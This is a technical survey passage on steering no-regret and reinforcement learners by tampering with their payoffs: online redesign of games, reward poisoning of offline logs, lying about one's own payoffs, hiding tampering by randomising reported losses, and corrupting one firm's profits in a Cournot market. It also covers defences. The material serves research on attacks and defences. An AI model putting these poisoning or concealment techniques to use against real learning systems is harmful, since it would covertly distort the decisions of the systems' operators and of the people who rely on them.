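In the redesigned prisoner's dilemma, *g* = 0.5. Ignoring constants, each player has a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds and so can confess at most 100/0.5 = 200 times. At most 400 rounds are therefore off target. A round with one confessor costs 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 and mutual confession costs nothing, so the total cost is at most 400 × 5 = 2,000.

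The constants matter a good deal, though. Ma and colleagues used the EXP3.P algorithm in their experiments, and its published regret bound limits off-target rounds in this game to about 124√*T*. For a run of 10,000 rounds, that limit is 12,400, which is more than the total number of rounds, so the bound is uninformative. For ten million rounds, it is about 390,000, or 4% of play.

### Four simulated games

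Ma and colleagues simulated four games with EXP3.P players and averaged each result over 5 trials. Each table cell gives the share of rounds at the target, followed by the average cost per round. The last column gives the cost per round multiplied by the number of rounds.

| Game and target | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | Total cost, shortest and longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
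| Prisoner's dilemma: both silent | 85%, 0.71 | 94%, 0.28 | 98%, 0.09 | 99%, 0.03 | 7,100 and 300,000 |
| Volunteer's dilemma: all three volunteer | 60%, 0.98 | 82%, 0.44 | 94%, 0.15 | 98%, 0.05 | 9,800 and 500,000 |
| Shared pasture: 10 sheep each | 41%, 9.4 | 77%, 4.2 | 92%, 1.4 | 98%, 0.5 | 94,000 and 5 million |
| Rock-paper-scissors: rock against paper | 34%, 1.7 | 60%, 1.2 | 76%, 0.73 | 88%, 0.40 | 17,000 and 4 million |

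The results for the prisoner's dilemma were much better than the guarantee, with about 1,500 off-target rounds in the shortest run. Each round in which only one player confessed cost 5, so the total cost of 7,100 corresponds to 1,420 such rounds. That is close to the total number of off-target rounds, so the players rarely confessed together.

"Small cost" here means small per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cost per round fell to about a twenty-fourth of its starting value, while the total cost rose about 42-fold. The total would keep rising because players who continue to explore keep landing in altered cells, so a manipulator with a fixed budget would eventually run out.

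In the three-player volunteer's dilemma, volunteers get 0 and free riders gain 1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses 10. Every equilibrium in which the players don't randomise therefore has free riders. The redesign, with ρ = 1, makes a lone free rider lose ⅔ instead of gaining 1 and gives each of the two volunteers ⅓. Volunteering is then better by at least ⅔ whatever the others do, and the payoffs when all three volunteer are unchanged.

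In the pasture game, two farmers each graze up to 15 sheep, and the price of a sheep is √(30 − n), where n is the total number grazed. In equilibrium each grazes 12 and earns about 29.4. If each grazed 10, each would earn about 31.6, but either could then earn about 34.4 by grazing 13. The redesign raises the payoff for grazing 10 and penalises grazing more when the other farmer shows restraint. Many cells of the payoff table need no change because the payoffs for the alternatives are already low enough.

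In this example, a well-meaning manipulator might have to wait a long time for the redesign to be worth its cost. Moving from the equilibrium to the target raises the farmers' joint earnings by about 4.5 per round. By Ma and colleagues' measure, which counts every tax and subsidy as an expense, the redesign costs 9.4 per round over the first 10,000 rounds. It is clearly worth it only in the longer runs, where the cost falls to 1.4 and then 0.5 per round. A government that spent its tax receipts on the subsidies would have a much smaller net expense.

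### Targets at the edge of the payoff range

Interior design fails when a player already has the largest possible loss at the target. Suppose the manipulator wants player 1 to play rock and player 2 to play paper in rock-paper-scissors, where a win counts as a loss of −1, a tie as 0 and a defeat as 1. Player 1 then has a loss of 1 every time, so the manipulator can't make any other move worse than rock without going outside the game's range.

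The manipulator must therefore improve the target for player 1, which breaks the first rule. Ma and colleagues limit the damage with a redesign that fades over time. They blend two tables. The first applies the interior formula as if both players tied at the target, so rock and paper are strictly dominant. The second fills every cell with the target's original outcome, a defeat for player 1 and a win for player 2. In round *t* the first table has the weight

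$$w_t=t^{\,\alpha+\epsilon-1}$$

where α is the exponent of the players' regret (½ for EXP3.P) and ε is a small number that the manipulator chooses. As the weight falls, the target's losses return to their original values, so each round at the target costs less than the one before. The advantage of the target action shrinks at the same rate. But the advantages that a player forgoes by always choosing another action still add up to about $T^{\alpha+\epsilon}$, faster than its regret can grow, so it can't stay away for long.

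With ε = 0.3, player 1's loss at the target is 0 in the first round, 0.75 in round 1,000 and 0.96 in round 10 million. Rock's advantage over the other actions falls from 0.5 to about 0.13 and then 0.02.

A larger ε keeps the players at the target more often but makes the redesign fade more slowly. In theory, the total cost for EXP3.P players grows most slowly when ε = ¼. The cost and the number of off-target rounds then both grow like $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, each is about 32,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for a target with room around it. In the simulations, the total cost was lowest with ε between 0.3 and 0.4. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to runs that were too short, and in further runs of up to 100 million rounds, the lowest-cost ε moved towards ¼.

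### Natural values and detection

In rock-paper-scissors, a loss of 0.75 would reveal the manipulation, so Ma and colleagues replace each intermediate loss with a random draw between the two extremes, weighted to keep the average the same. For a loss of 0.75, the manipulator tells the player it lost with probability 0.875 and that it won with probability 0.125. The results were almost the same as with fractional losses. With ε = 0.3, the players were at the target in 35%, 59%, 75% and 88% of rounds in the four runs.

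Ma and colleagues call the random version "less detectable", but their experiments didn't include anyone trying to detect it. Each result looks normal on its own, but a player that kept a simple tally would notice a pattern that one updating its choices only from its latest payoff would miss. The draws use only the two extremes, so nobody ever ties, although two players choosing at random would tie in a third of rounds. By round 1,000, player 1 is told that it lost between 81% and 94% of the time, depending on the cell, even though playing at random in the real game would hold its losses to a third. The draws also don't keep the game zero-sum, so two players who compared notes might find that both had "won" the same round.

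### The smallest change that works

The interior formula guarantees that the target action dominates, but not necessarily with the smallest change. In the prisoner's dilemma, it changes the losses by 5 in each cell with a lone confessor. The redesign in the first section, which set both losses in those cells to 3, changes them by only 4 and gives silence an advantage of 1 instead of 0.5.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, studied how to find the exact smallest change when every payoff must come from a fixed list, such as letter grades or whole-dollar wages. Their manipulator rewrites the payoff table once and tries to keep the total change small, counting every cell, including any the players never visit.

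In a two-player zero-sum game, the list of permitted payoffs must contain at least three values. Each player must earn less by switching away from the target alone, so player 1's payoff must fall if player 1 switches and rise if player 2 does. The list therefore needs a value below player 1's payoff at the target and another above it. In other games, two values are enough for any number of players. The manipulator gives the higher value to every player who follows the target and the lower value to every player who doesn't, which makes the target action strictly dominant.

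In a zero-sum game, the manipulator doesn't need to make the target actions dominant. Han and colleagues use the fact that if such a game has a strict equilibrium, where each player would lose by switching alone, it has no other equilibrium, including coarse correlated ones. The average play of no-regret learners must therefore approach the strict equilibrium.

A small example has two players with two actions each, and the permitted payoffs are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The entries are the payoffs of player 1, who picks the row, and the target is the top left cell.

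$$\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{bmatrix}1&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix}\quad\text{or}\quad\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\-1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

In the original game, player 1 gets 0 from either row when player 2 picks the left column, so it has no incentive to stay at the target. Raising the top left entry by 1 fixes this, and so does lowering the bottom left entry by 1. Han and colleagues count both as a total change of 1, but their effects are very different when the players are learners. Raising the top left entry changes the payoff in every round at the target, while lowering the bottom left entry changes it only when player 1 plays the bottom row.

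The algorithm for zero-sum games finds the smallest change by trying each permitted value for the target cell. For each one, it sets every other cell in the target's row and column to the nearest permitted value that keeps the target a strict equilibrium, and rounds the remaining cells to the nearest permitted value. Because there is a smallest gap between permitted values, "strictly better" means at least one step better. Continuous payoffs have no smallest step, so earlier methods had to use an arbitrary margin and could give only an approximate answer. In tests on random games with six actions per player, the algorithm always made the target the only Nash equilibrium, and its changes were the same size as those from a slower, general-purpose method.

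The algorithm for other games finds the smallest change that makes the target action strictly dominant. Han and colleagues point out that a target can be the only equilibrium without being dominant, so a smaller change might sometimes work. For the prisoner's dilemma with prison terms in whole years from 1 to 5, the smallest change that makes silence dominant adds up to 8, the same total as the redesign in the first section.

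A larger rewrite can have a lower bound on its cost against learners than a smaller one. Suppose the manipulator gives silence an advantage of just 0.5 by setting the lone confessor's loss to 2.5 and the lone silent player's to 3.5. The manipulator's cost is then 3 per lone confession. Setting these losses to 5 and 1 instead raises that cost to 8, but it also raises the advantage to 3, so a player with regret *R* can confess at most *R*/3 times instead of 2*R* times. The bound on the total cost falls from 6*R* to about 2.7*R* per player. A manipulator who fears an inspection of the table would still prefer the smaller rewrite.

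### Targets that involve chance

All these targets consist of one action per player. In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) also allow targets in which players randomise. They look for the smallest change to a zero-sum Markov game that makes the target its only equilibrium and puts the game's value, the average payoff that player 1 can guarantee, within a chosen range. A manipulator could therefore choose both how the players behave and which of them wins on average.

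In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose that when paper beats rock, the winner gains 2 instead of 1 and the loser loses 2 instead of 1. The only equilibrium is now to play scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Scissors becomes more common, although its own payoffs are unchanged.

Such a target gives each player less reason to stick to it, because a player who randomises in equilibrium must do equally well with each action it uses and so loses nothing by choosing just one of them. Only a profile without randomness can therefore be a strict Nash equilibrium. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria*, showed that with recommendations, random outcomes can be strict equilibria too. If someone flips a coin and tells the two drivers on the narrow road either both to keep left or both to keep right, the outcome is random, but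 either driver would do worse by disobeying alone.

McMahan and colleagues study a manipulator who can change rewards within a limit but not how the situation evolves, much as a government can change tolls more easily than it can rebuild roads. They work out which behaviours this manipulator can make strict and use linear programs to find the best rewards. Strictness matters because many classical designs leave players indifferent between the intended action and another, so a slightly irrational player may switch to the other.

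The argument that players will comply assumes that the manipulator announces the target, that the players can check it against the published rewards, and that each player believes the others will follow it. Learners with bandit feedback can't make that check or form that belief. A game with a strict equilibrium may also have other equilibria, so when the players are learners in a general game, making the target actions dominant remains the safer aim.

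### What the manipulator must know and control

The manipulator in Ma and colleagues' work knows the whole original game, but the interior formula uses only the players' losses at the target and the range of possible losses. The other original losses matter only for the extra step that reduces the manipulator's cost. A small mistake about the losses at the target can add up, however. If the manipulator writes 2.01 instead of 2 for each suspect's loss at mutual silence, it incurs a cost of 0.02 in nearly every round, or about 200,000 over ten million rounds. An intruder who can see the true payoffs avoids this cost by passing them on unchanged whenever the players reach the target.

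The guarantee also assumes that the manipulator starts in the first round. Suppose the two suspects have already confessed together for a million rounds of the original game. Confession has then outperformed silence by 1 per round, or a million in total. After the redesign, silence gains 2.5 on confession in each further round of mutual confession, so it needs 400,000 rounds to catch up. Until then, a low-regret player may go on confessing. The manipulator doesn't have to alter any losses during this delay, because the redesign leaves the losses for mutual confession unchanged. In a game where the redesign did change them, the manipulator would have to alter losses in every round of the delay. Algorithms that forget old payoffs, or keep exploring heavily, might switch sooner.

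Control over every cell is the hardest condition to meet. The manipulator must see what all the players did and be able to raise or lower each one's payoff. If it could change only player 1's losses in the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 would still learn to stay silent, because silence is its dominant strategy in the new table. But player 2 would keep confessing, so the manipulator would have to reduce player 1's loss by 3.5, from 5 to 1.5, in nearly every round indefinitely. The players would never settle at the target.

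*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) considers a mediator that can reveal information and make payments but cannot rewrite the game. In some games without strictly dominant actions, such a mediator cannot steer no-regret players to its target with payments that grow sublinearly.

Ma and colleagues left defences to future work. Han and colleagues suggest checking the payoffs carefully for small changes. This makes tampering less worthwhile, perhaps so much that the attacker does best to leave the game alone. They didn't test the idea, and it requires a trusted copy of the original payoffs, such as a company's published bonus scheme. An agent that learns the payoffs only by playing has no such copy, and if the tampering began in the first round, it has no earlier payoffs of its own to compare with either.

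## False rewards in games with many steps

The manipulator in Ma and colleagues' work acts in every round, while the players are still learning. Many agents instead learn from a log of past play, because trial and error with real cars, patients or money would be slow or dangerous. Researchers call this offline learning. An attacker who can edit the log needs to do so only once, before training begins. The agents cannot catch a false reward by trying the action again.

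### Poisoning a log

In *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents learn from a log of many past episodes that records the state, every agent's action and every agent's reward at each step. Each agent sees everyone's actions but only its own rewards. The attacker can read the whole log and change any reward, provided the new value is within the normal range, but it can't change the states or actions. It wants the agents to learn a target policy while keeping the total size of its changes as small as possible. It doesn't know the agents' algorithms and assumes only that they will choose a strictly dominant action if they have one.

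Because an average from a few records can be inaccurate, a careful learner puts a confidence interval around it. This is a range that probably contains the true value and narrows roughly like 1/√*N* as the number of records *N* grows. Many different games then fit the same log, so to be sure of success, the attacker makes the target action strictly dominant in all of them. This requires the lowest value in the target action's interval to exceed the highest value in every alternative's interval by a small margin, whatever the other agents do.

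Take a log of 16 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with four records of each action profile. Suppose the learners allow for an error of 1/√*N* on either side of each average, and the attacker wants both players to stay silent, with a margin of 0.1. Each interval extends 0.5 either way, so the average loss for confessing must exceed the average loss for silence by 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1. In the true records it is lower by 1. The attacker must therefore shift the comparison by 2.1, for each player and against each action of the other player. It can do this by changing only the eight records with a lone confessor. The average losses become:

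| | Player 2 stays silent | Player 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays silent** | 2, 2 | 2.9, 3.1 (was 5, 1) |
| **Player 1 confesses** | 3.1, 2.9 (was 1, 5) | 4, 4 |

The attacker changes each player's reward by 2.1 in each of the eight records, so the total change is 33.6, or an average of 2.1 per record in the log. With 100 records of each profile, the allowance for error shrinks to 0.1 and the necessary shift to 1.3. The total change rises to 520, but the average per record falls to 1.3. A learner's caution means the attacker has to change the rewards more, but this protection weakens as the log grows.

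In larger games, the attacker can find the smallest changes needed with a linear program, a minimisation problem with linear constraints that standard software solves efficiently. The log must contain at least one record of every action profile in every state at every step, because the attacker cannot edit a missing record and some learners would fill the gap in a way that defeats the attack.

### Working back from the last step

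In a task with several steps, an agent weighs both an action's immediate reward and the situation it leads to. The attacker therefore starts its calculation at the last step, where only the immediate reward counts. It works out the lowest and highest totals that the agents could plausibly expect from that step, adds them to the rewards one step earlier, and continues back to the start. The uncertainty grows with each step back, because the agents are unsure about later rewards and about how likely each next state is. The attacker solves one linear program for all the steps, so it can correct an agent's preference at an early step by changing a later reward if that requires a smaller total change.

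If the intervals are too wide, the attacker may not be able to separate them without leaving the normal range of rewards. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the margin is 0.1, there are four action profiles and the intervals hold with 95% confidence. In a one-step game, 20 records of each profile are enough for the attack. In a ten-step game with 100 states, about 1,500 records of each profile in each state and step are enough, or about 6 million in all. An attack may still be possible with fewer records, and a learner that ignores uncertainty is vulnerable even with one record per profile.

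The total change an attacker must make to the rewards can grow exponentially with the number of agents, because a dominant action must beat the alternatives against every combination of the other agents' actions. With two actions each, two agents have 4 such comparisons, ten have 5,120 and twenty have about 10 million. In the worst case, the attacker has to change rewards for every comparison. The attack also requires a log that contains every action profile, and few real logs with so many agents would be that complete.

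### A false equilibrium

For two-player zero-sum games, the attack in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) needs less data. It makes the target a strict Nash equilibrium instead of making each player's target action dominant. As in Han and colleagues' work, this rules out any other equilibrium. Players in a zero-sum game can combine their parts of different equilibria, and the result is still an equilibrium. If player 1 acted differently in a second equilibrium, player 1's strategy there would therefore also be a best reply to player 2's target action, which strictness excludes. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that a target without randomness must be strict to be the only equilibrium.

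The condition applies only to profiles in which at least one player follows the target, so only those need to appear in the log. With two players and ten actions each, that is 19 of the 100 profiles. The learners' estimates for the other 81 do not affect the result.

Wu and colleagues' smallest example is a log of five rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The attacker wants both players to choose rock. The entries are player 1's payoffs, and player 2's payoffs are their negatives.

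| | Player 2: rock | Player 2: paper | Player 2: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: rock** | 0 | 0.01 (was −1) | 1 |
| **Player 1: paper** | −0.01 (was 1) | no record | no record |
| **Player 1: scissors** | −1 | no record | no record |

The attacker changes the rewards in two records by a total of 2.02. In the edited log, rock narrowly beats paper whichever player chooses it, so both players learn to choose rock every time. In the real game, either of them could win every round by switching to paper, but neither has an accurate record of paper beating rock.

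If the learners use confidence intervals, games with more steps require more data. In Wu and colleagues' sufficient condition for success, the maximum width of each reward's interval is inversely proportional to the number of steps. To meet this condition, a ten-step game needs intervals a tenth as wide as a one-step game does, and so about a hundred times as many records of each profile.

In a second test, two players each chose heads or tails, and the attacker wanted both to choose heads. With 100 random records of each pair of choices, the attack changed the rewards by a total of 99 on average, compared with 198 for the earlier attack that makes the target dominant. This comparison probably overstates the difference. Player 1 earned about 0.5 when the choices matched and −0.5 when they didn't. Raising its payoff for playing heads against tails by slightly more than 1 makes heads against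 heads a strict equilibrium and also makes heads dominant for both players. The earlier attack edits each player's rewards separately, so its total may include the same change twice.

An attacker generally can't make learners adopt a target strategy that involves chance. Slightly different payoffs lead to slightly different equilibrium probabilities, so the attacker can't make learners who are even a little unsure of the payoffs settle on exact probabilities.

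### Lying about one's own payoffs

Some attackers don't need access to a log. A player's best action often depends on what its opponent wants, and the opponent can lie about that. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who is one of two players. The attacker knows both players' payoffs, while the victim knows only its own and what it has heard about the attacker's. In the paper's example, the victim picks the row and its payoff is listed first.

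| | Attacker plays left | Attacker plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays up** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Victim plays down** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Left is never worse than right for the attacker. A victim who knows this chooses down and gets 1, while the attacker gets nothing. But if the attacker convinces the victim that it prefers right, the victim chooses up, expecting to get 1. The attacker then chooses left and gets 5, and the victim gets nothing.

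Finding the best lie is hard in general, but it becomes manageable if the attacker considers only lies that make one of its own actions look dominant. The attacker tries each action, works out how the victim would reply, and finds its own best answer to that reply. In a game with several steps, it does this in every state, starting from the last step. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The method relies on the victim's belief that a rational opponent never chooses a strictly dominated action. McMahan and colleagues find this assumption in all standard multi-agent learning algorithms.

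A victim can ignore the claim and maximize the payoff it can guarantee. In the example, it would choose up or down with equal probability and average 0.5 whatever the attacker does, half of what it would get if it knew the truth. The attacker would still average 2.5 by playing left. The analysis also fixes the victim's belief before play begins, but a victim that met the same opponent repeatedly would see it choose left every time and could stop believing the claim.

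### Learning from a partly false log

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) designed learners for partly false logs. An adversary inspects the log and replaces up to a share ε of its records with anything it likes. The learner must then find policies for both players that are close to a Nash equilibrium. Its error is the total the two players could gain if each switched to its best reply. Nika and colleagues describe their results as the first of this kind for such games.

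Nika and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee an error below the order of *Hd*ε, where *H* is the number of steps and *d* is the number of features that describe the rewards and transitions. In the simplest case, each cell of the payoff table is its own feature. If each cell holds 1/*d* of the records, an adversary who controls a share ε of the whole log can supply a share *d*ε of one cell's records.

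Suppose a log has 900 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, 100 for each of the nine profiles. With nine false records, ε is 1% and the limit is on the order of 0.09 per round. To make both players choose rock, an attacker who can only turn wins into losses or losses into wins must change 51 records in each of two cells, or 11% of the log. The limit is then about 1, the most a player can win in a round, so the guarantee is useless. The defence therefore helps only if the attacker can change only a small part of the log.

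The learner works backwards through the steps. Instead of ordinary least squares, which a single extreme entry can distort without limit, it uses a method that reduces the influence of false entries. It makes a cautious estimate for each player where data are thin or possibly corrupt. The guarantee depends on what the log covers.

| What the log must cover | What the adversary may change | Error due to corruption, ignoring constants |
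|---|---|---|
| All features, even after the corruption | Anything | $H^2d\,\varepsilon$ |
| The equilibrium and departures by one player, even after the corruption | Rewards and next states | $H^2d\,\varepsilon$ |
| The equilibrium and departures by one player, before the corruption | Anything | $H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |

The first two errors exceed the unavoidable one by a factor of *H*. The third is much larger when ε is small, because its formula uses √ε, which turns a corrupted share of 1% into 10%. A mild extra assumption about the features replaces √ε with ε, but raises the power of *d* to 3.

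If the logs contain no corruption and the learner assumes none, the second method's guarantee matches the best earlier one for clean logs. Its error shrinks like 1/√*K* as the number of episodes *K* grows. If the learner assumes 1% corruption, the guarantee is weaker even when the logs are clean, because the safety margin depends on the assumed share.

The learner can't avoid this problem by leaving the share of corrupted data unspecified. Unless the log covers all features, any method that finds the equilibrium from clean data will fail in some game with a corrupted log, where its error is at least 0.5 with a probability of at least a quarter.

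In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) protect a single agent without limiting how many rewards may be false. They assume instead that the attacker made the smallest change to the rewards that puts its target policy ahead of all others by a certain margin. The agent considers every set of true rewards that such an attack could have turned into the ones it sees, then chooses the policy whose lowest return across these sets is highest.

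Suppose an agent sees rewards of 5 and 4.9 for two options and expects an attacker to leave a margin of 0.1. If the attacker keeps the sum of squared changes as small as possible, it moves both rewards by the same amount *x*, so the true values may be 5 − *x* and 4.9 + *x*. If the agent chooses each option half the time, it earns 4.95 on average, whatever *x* is. If the true rewards were 3 and 6.9, an agent that trusted the rewards it saw would earn only 3. If nobody tampered with the rewards, the precaution lowers the agent's average reward by 0.05 per choice. But an attacker could avoid suspicion by making a slightly larger change, so that the agent sees 5 and 4.5. The agent would then choose the first option every time.

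### Changing only actions or only rewards during play

Agents that learn while they play keep receiving new rewards, so an attacker has to keep intervening. In Liu and Lai's model, the attacker sits between the agents and the environment and can replace an action before it takes effect or a reward before the agent receives it. As in Ma and colleagues' work, the attacker aims to keep both the agents' departures from the target and the attack cost sublinear, but the attack cost here also includes replaced actions.

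Liu and Lai use a one-step game to show that replacing actions may not be enough. Two agents always receive the same reward: 1 each if both cooperate, 0.5 each if only one does, and 0.1 each if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect. Replacing actions only swaps one of these outcomes for another, and none is worse than mutual defection, so the attacker can't punish an agent for cooperating. It must instead make defecting more attractive by sometimes turning mutual defection into a better outcome. If it turns one mutual defection in ten into mutual cooperation, the average reward when both agents choose to defect rises to 0.19. But the attacker then has to intervene in about 100,000 of every million rounds.

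An attacker who can change rewards could easily succeed in this game by giving 0 to any agent that cooperates. Liu and Lai's second example adds a step to defeat such an attacker, provided that the altered rewards stay between 0 and 1. The agents start in state A and then move to B or C, and the attacker wants them to defect in every state. If both agents defect, each receives 0.2 in A, 0.1 in B and 0.9 in C. The other rewards are the same as before in all three states. If both agents defect in A, they move to B with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1. After any other pair of actions in A, these probabilities are reversed.

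An agent that follows the target expects 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38. If it alone cooperates in A and both agents defect afterwards, it expects 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.32. The attacker can reduce the 0.5 to 0, but the agent still expects 0.82, because it is more likely to reach C. To remove the remaining advantage of 0.44, the attacker has to change a reward that agents also receive when they follow the target.

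Lowering the reward for mutual defection in C from 0.9 to about 0.35 changes the rewards least in total, because agents following the target policy reach C in only a tenth of episodes. The changes still add up to about 0.11 per episode for the two agents together, or 110,000 over a million episodes.

Changing only actions or only rewards works for some targets. Replacing actions can be enough if, in every state, some action profile is worse for every agent than the target, because the attacker can use that profile as a punishment. Changing rewards can be enough if the target's rewards are high enough to leave room for a penalty larger than anything an agent could gain later. This condition is hard to meet in long tasks. In a ten-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, it requires all average rewards to lie within about 0.11 of one another. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary,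 whereas Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found an exact test for a single learner.

### Changing both

Liu and Lai's mixed attack changes nothing when an agent takes the target action. When the agent chooses any other action, the attacker replaces it with the target action and changes the agent's reward to 0. The environment then moves on as if the agent had chosen the target action, so the agent cannot reach a better state by choosing a different one. In the two-step example, an agent who cooperates in A now expects 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.38 for defecting.

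This is a gray-box attack, so the attacker needs to know only the target policy in advance. But during play, the attacker must see the state and every agent's action, and be able to replace any agent's action and reward. The target policy must also give every agent an average reward above 0 in every state, because otherwise a reward of 0 would not be a punishment.

If the lowest of these average rewards is $R_{\min}$ and each of *m* agents has regret of at most *R*, the agents depart from the target at most $mR/R_{\min}$ times in total. The attack's cost is at most twice that number. For example, if the lowest average reward is 0.1 and two agents each have regret of 1,000 after a million steps, they depart from the target at most 20,000 times and the attack's cost is at most 40,000.

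A black-box attacker, which starts without a target policy, can find one by experiment. At first it dictates every action, gives the agents a reward of 1 whatever happens, and observes the rewards it receives itself. It then uses the mixed attack to install the best policy it has found. Liu and Lai analysed this approach against V-learning, an algorithm in which each agent learns separately. If the attacker explores for $K^{2/3}$ of $K$ episodes (for example, 10,000 out of a million), the total amount of tampering and the attacker's shortfall from the best possible result both grow no faster than $K^{2/3}$.

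In simulations of ten million episodes with V-learning agents, the mixed attack's total manipulation in the two-step example grew more slowly than the number of episodes. For attacks that changed only actions or only rewards, it grew in proportion to the number of episodes. Liu and Lai also simulated three robots that collect cans. If all three search, each earns 0.5 on average, while a robot that searches alone earns 1.1. The attacker tried either to raise the first robot's rewards or to lower the other two's. An attacker who had to explore did nearly as well as one who already had the target policy.

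Liu and Lai assume that the agents don't know about the attacker, and they leave defences to future work. Replacing a physical action may be hard to hide, since a robot could compare its commands with its own motor readings. A reward of exactly 0 after every departure would also stand out in a task where rewards normally vary.

### Why one-step attacks can still be cheap

Ma and colleagues' fading redesign reached even targets at the edge of the payoff range, with a total change to the payoffs that grew sublinearly. This is consistent with Liu and Lai's limits, which apply only to attackers that follow a fixed rule based on the current state and actions.

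A similar method should work in Liu and Lai's one-step example. Whatever actions the agents choose, the attacker could replace them with mutual defection, or occasionally with mutual cooperation. The chance of mutual cooperation would be higher when more agents defect, and would slowly shrink towards zero over time. Defecting would then always be slightly better for each agent, and the amount of manipulation per round would fall towards zero.

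Fading doesn't solve the two-step example. In a one-step game, departing from the target affects only that round's reward, which an attacker who controls rewards can always reduce to the lowest value in the range. Departing then earns the agent no more than following the target, and a fading bonus is enough to break any tie. In the two-step game, departing also improves the agent's chance of reaching C. Departing keeps its advantage of 0.44 in every episode unless the attacker keeps changing the rewards that agents receive for following the target.

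An attacker that remembers agents' earlier actions might avoid this drawback. It could reduce the rewards in C to 0 only when an agent had departed from the target in A. Agents on target would receive their true rewards, and a learner that judged its actions by the total reward for the whole episode would find that departing doesn't increase that total. This method might fail against V-learning, which keeps one estimate of the value of each state. Its estimate for C would mix the false zeros with the true rewards of 0.9, so C could still look worth reaching.

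## Corrupting the payoffs of a single firm

The manipulators in the last two sections could usually change every player's payoffs. Yao and colleagues studied an attacker who can reach only one player, for example by breaking into one company's systems or recruiting an insider there. The other players always receive true payoffs and change their behavior only in response to the corrupted player.

### A market with one resting point

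The clearest example is Cournot competition, a model from 1838 in which firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make. The price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms face a price margin (price minus unit cost) of 12 minus their total output. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. If the firms make $x_1$ and $x_2$ units, firm 1's profit is $x_1(12-x_1-x_2)$, so its best output is $(12-x_2)/2$. Likewise, firm 2's best output is $(12-x_1)/2$. Both firms do their best against each other only when each makes 4 units. The margin is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

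Yao and colleagues' proof covers strongly monotone games, a class that includes Cournot competition. Let $v_i(x)$ be player *i*'s marginal payoff, the rate at which its payoff rises as it increases its own action. A game is strongly monotone if, for some β > 0 and any two action profiles *x* and *x′*,

$$\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)\bigl(v_i(x')-v_i(x)\bigr)\le-\beta\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$$

In the duopoly, each firm's marginal profit is 12 minus twice its own output minus its rival's. Both marginal profits are zero when each firm produces 4. If firm 1 produces 5 and firm 2 produces 3, their marginal profits become −1 and 1, so each has a reason to move back toward 4. The left side of the formula is then −2 and the squared distance is 2, so β can be at most 1, and β = 1 works for every pair of profiles. The paper's appendix gives a value twice as large. Strong monotonicity guarantees a single equilibrium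 and lets simple learners find it.

The firms don't need to know the demand curve to approach equilibrium. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces an algorithm, MD-SCB, in which each firm nudges its output up or down at random, sees its profit, and gradually learns which direction is more profitable. If all the firms use it, their average squared distance from equilibrium after $T$ rounds shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. An older algorithm, MAMD, has a rate of $T^{-1/3}$. Ignoring constants, the squared distance after a million rounds is 0.001 for MD-SCB and 0.01 for MAMD.

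### A false profit curve

The attacker chooses a victim *k* and a shift δ. After each round, it replaces the victim's payoff $u_k$ with

$$\tilde u_k(x_k,x_{-k})=u_k(x_k+\delta,x_{-k})-u_k(B,x_{-k})+u_k(B-\delta,x_{-k})$$

where *B* is the victim's true best action against the others' current actions. The first term slides the victim's payoff curve sideways, so that its peak is at *B* − δ. The other two terms lower the curve until this new peak touches the true curve. The victim therefore learns to choose *B* − δ, and whenever it does so, the payoff it sees is true.

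With a shift of 0.75 in the duopoly, the correction to firm 1's profit simplifies to $1.5\,(5.25-x_2/2-x_1)$. This is 1.5 times the gap between the output that now looks best to firm 1 and the output it actually chose. If firm 2 makes 4.5 units, firm 1 faces these profits:

| Firm 1's output | True profit | Correction | Profit firm 1 sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.00 | +1.50 | 12.50 |
| 3 | 13.50 | 0 | 13.50 |
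| 3.75 | 14.06 | −1.13 | 12.94 |
| 4 | 14.00 | −1.50 | 12.50 |

Firm 1's best output is really 3.75, but its corrupted payoffs make 3 look best. Firm 2's best reply to 3 is 4.5, so neither firm sees a reason to change its output.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of firms 1 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 3 and 4.5 |
| Price margin | 4 | 4.5 |
| Profits of firms 1 and 2 | 16 and 16 | 13.5 and 20.25 |

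Firm 2, whose payoffs are not corrupted, gains 4.25 per round, so it has a motive to carry out the attack. With a shift of 3, firm 1 would stop producing and firm 2 would earn the monopoly profit of 36.

The attack can benefit the firm whose payoffs it corrupts. A shift of −0.75 makes firm 1 produce too much, and the outputs settle at 5 and 3.5. Firm 1 then earns 17.5 and firm 2 earns 12.25, because firm 2 cuts back when firm 1 expands. A firm could in principle profit by feeding its own pricing software false numbers.

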